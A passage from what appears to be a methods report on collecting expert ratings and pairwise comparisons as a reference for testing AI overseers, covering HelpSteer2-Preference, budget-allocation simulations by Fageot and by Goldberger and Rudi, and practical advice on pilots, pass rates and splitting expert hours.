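The baseline work that outputs are compared against can also change over time. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that they could replace the professionals' work with that of increasingly strong models, so that win rates never reach a ceiling. Win rates from before and after such a change would be relative to different baselines. To connect the two sets of win rates, experts would have to compare the old baseline work with the new.

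### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and comparisons for pairs of chatbot answers. Annotators rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

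The researchers trained reward models on ratings, on preferences, and on both, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the best one trained only on preferences scored 92.7. A model trained first on ratings and then on preferences, with more weight given to strong preferences, scored 93.7.

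That gain is small, given that a score of 93 on about 3,000 pairs has a standard error of roughly half a point. It came from one of three ways the researchers tried using preferences in the second stage. The other two scored 92.7 and 93.0, no better than ratings alone. The experiment suggests that preferences add some information to ratings, but not much for this purpose.

A second result seems to support the idea more strongly. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences can separate answers that a five-point scale can't. This is plausible, but the way they combined the votes could produce many such preferences by chance. Each pair had three to five annotators, and the researchers averaged only the three most similar votes. If each annotator picked an answer at random and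 called it "slightly better", three annotators would produce a consistent preference 25% of the time, four would 62.5% of the time, and five always would. New annotators would have to compare the same pairs to show how many of the preferences are real.

None of this tests whether the combined model's scores reflect how good an answer is, because RewardBench checks only which of two answers gets the higher score. The second stage of training uses only preferences, so it doesn't preserve the absolute level of the scores either. Researchers who want a reference for an overseer should keep the original ratings and preferences, including the "neither is valid" votes that Wang and colleagues left out of their training data.

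### Splitting a limited budget

If experts can't judge everything both ways, researchers have to divide the experts' time between ratings and comparisons. Fageot and colleagues simulated this with 100 items. When every item mattered equally and a comparison took as much effort as a rating, a mixture was no better than either format alone. The mixture did better when the best items mattered most, comparisons took more effort than ratings, and the researchers used early ratings to choose which items to compare.

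In one such case, the match with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with a mixture of the two. Any split that gave each format at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well. But the budget was large enough for 1,000 ratings of every item, which no expert panel could provide.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, studied much smaller budgets, enough for four ratings per item. Their method chooses each new judgment in light of the earlier ones. Ratings are a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the model is

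$$P(\text{thumbs-up for } i) = \Phi(\beta_0(s_i - \theta_0)), \qquad P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi(\beta_1(s_i - s_j))$$

where $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ measure how precise each kind of judgment is. The goal is to find the best few of 10 to 160 items. At each step, the method estimates how much a possible judgment would reduce uncertainty about items near the cutoff, divides this by its cost, and picks the judgment with the highest value. Near the end of the budget, it switches to judgments that could improve the selection immediately.

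In the simulations, ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, but a comparison used two or three times as much of the budget as a rating. The method used most of the first half of the budget on ratings, spread almost evenly across items at first. It then moved gradually to comparisons between items near the cutoff.

Goldberger and Rudi measured the loss in quality compared with picking the true best items. With ratings alone, the loss was 1.3 to 16 times as large as with a mixture of ratings and comparisons. Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison cost twice as much as a rating. When it cost three times as much, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixture.

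A simple rule that spent the first half of the budget on ratings and the second half on comparisons did nearly as well in some cases, but the full method beat it in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%. The full method needs estimates of how accurate the experts are. When the experts were much more accurate than assumed, its loss was 41% larger with 80 items and 74% larger with 160 than when it was given their true accuracy. All these results come from simulated evaluators.

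Goldberger and Rudi designed their method to find the best few items, which is the wrong goal for many overseer tests. The average quality of the whole set doesn't matter for that goal, so they adjusted the method not to reward ratings for revealing it. This suits a reference for best-of-N selection, but if every item is useless, the method will spend its budget identifying the least useless ones. To test an overseer that approves outputs, researchers should spend the budget on outputs near the acceptance bar, where another pass/fail verdict is most likely to change the result.

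### Choosing a reference

The first thing to settle is what the overseer will do, because this determines what the experts have to record.

| The overseer's job | What to collect | If expert time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best output for a task | Comparisons within tasks, with a tie option | Compare only the outputs that seem close |
| Approve or reject outputs | A pass/fail verdict on each output against a described bar | Judge fewer tasks, but keep some bad outputs |
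| Release the best output only if it is good enough | A ranking within each task and pass/fail verdicts | Rank the outputs and rate only the best |
| Find the weakest work across tasks | Ratings with described levels, from experts who each see a mix of tasks | Rate one or two outputs per task and rank the rest |

The next step is a pilot in which two or three experts rate and rank the outputs of about 20 tasks, to show how widely quality varies. If the ratings differ clearly within most tasks and the experts agree on them, the ratings already give the order, and comparisons will add little. If many outputs get the same rating, comparisons are worth the time only if the experts can see a difference between those outputs.

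The pilot also shows how many outputs pass. If 95 of 100 do, an overseer that approves everything is right 95% of the time, and only five outputs test whether it can catch bad work. The researchers should then add outputs from weaker systems, preferably ones that contain the kinds of mistakes the overseer will encounter in use.

It also helps to check whether an expert's ratings contradict her comparisons. If she ranks one summary above another but passes only the lower-ranked one, she may have made a mistake, or she may be ranking by style and passing by safety. In the second case, the experts should judge safety and style separately before anyone combines their verdicts.

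The number of expert hours available limits the size of the test. Suppose each task has four reports, and each report takes 15 minutes to read. An expert needs an hour to read the reports for one task, and ranking and rating them adds only a few minutes. With 120 hours of reading time, researchers could have three experts judge each of 40 tasks or one expert judge each of 120. Having three experts makes the verdict on each report more reliable, but the test covers fewer kinds of work.

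A good compromise is to have one expert judge 90 tasks and two others each judge the same 15 of those tasks, which also takes 120 hours. The 15 shared tasks show how often experts disagree, and so how much of an overseer's apparent error could be the experts' own. If they disagree a lot, the researchers should move hours from new tasks to second and third opinions. They should also report the overseer's score on order separately from its false approvals and false rejections, since a single combined number could make an overseer like X hard to spot.
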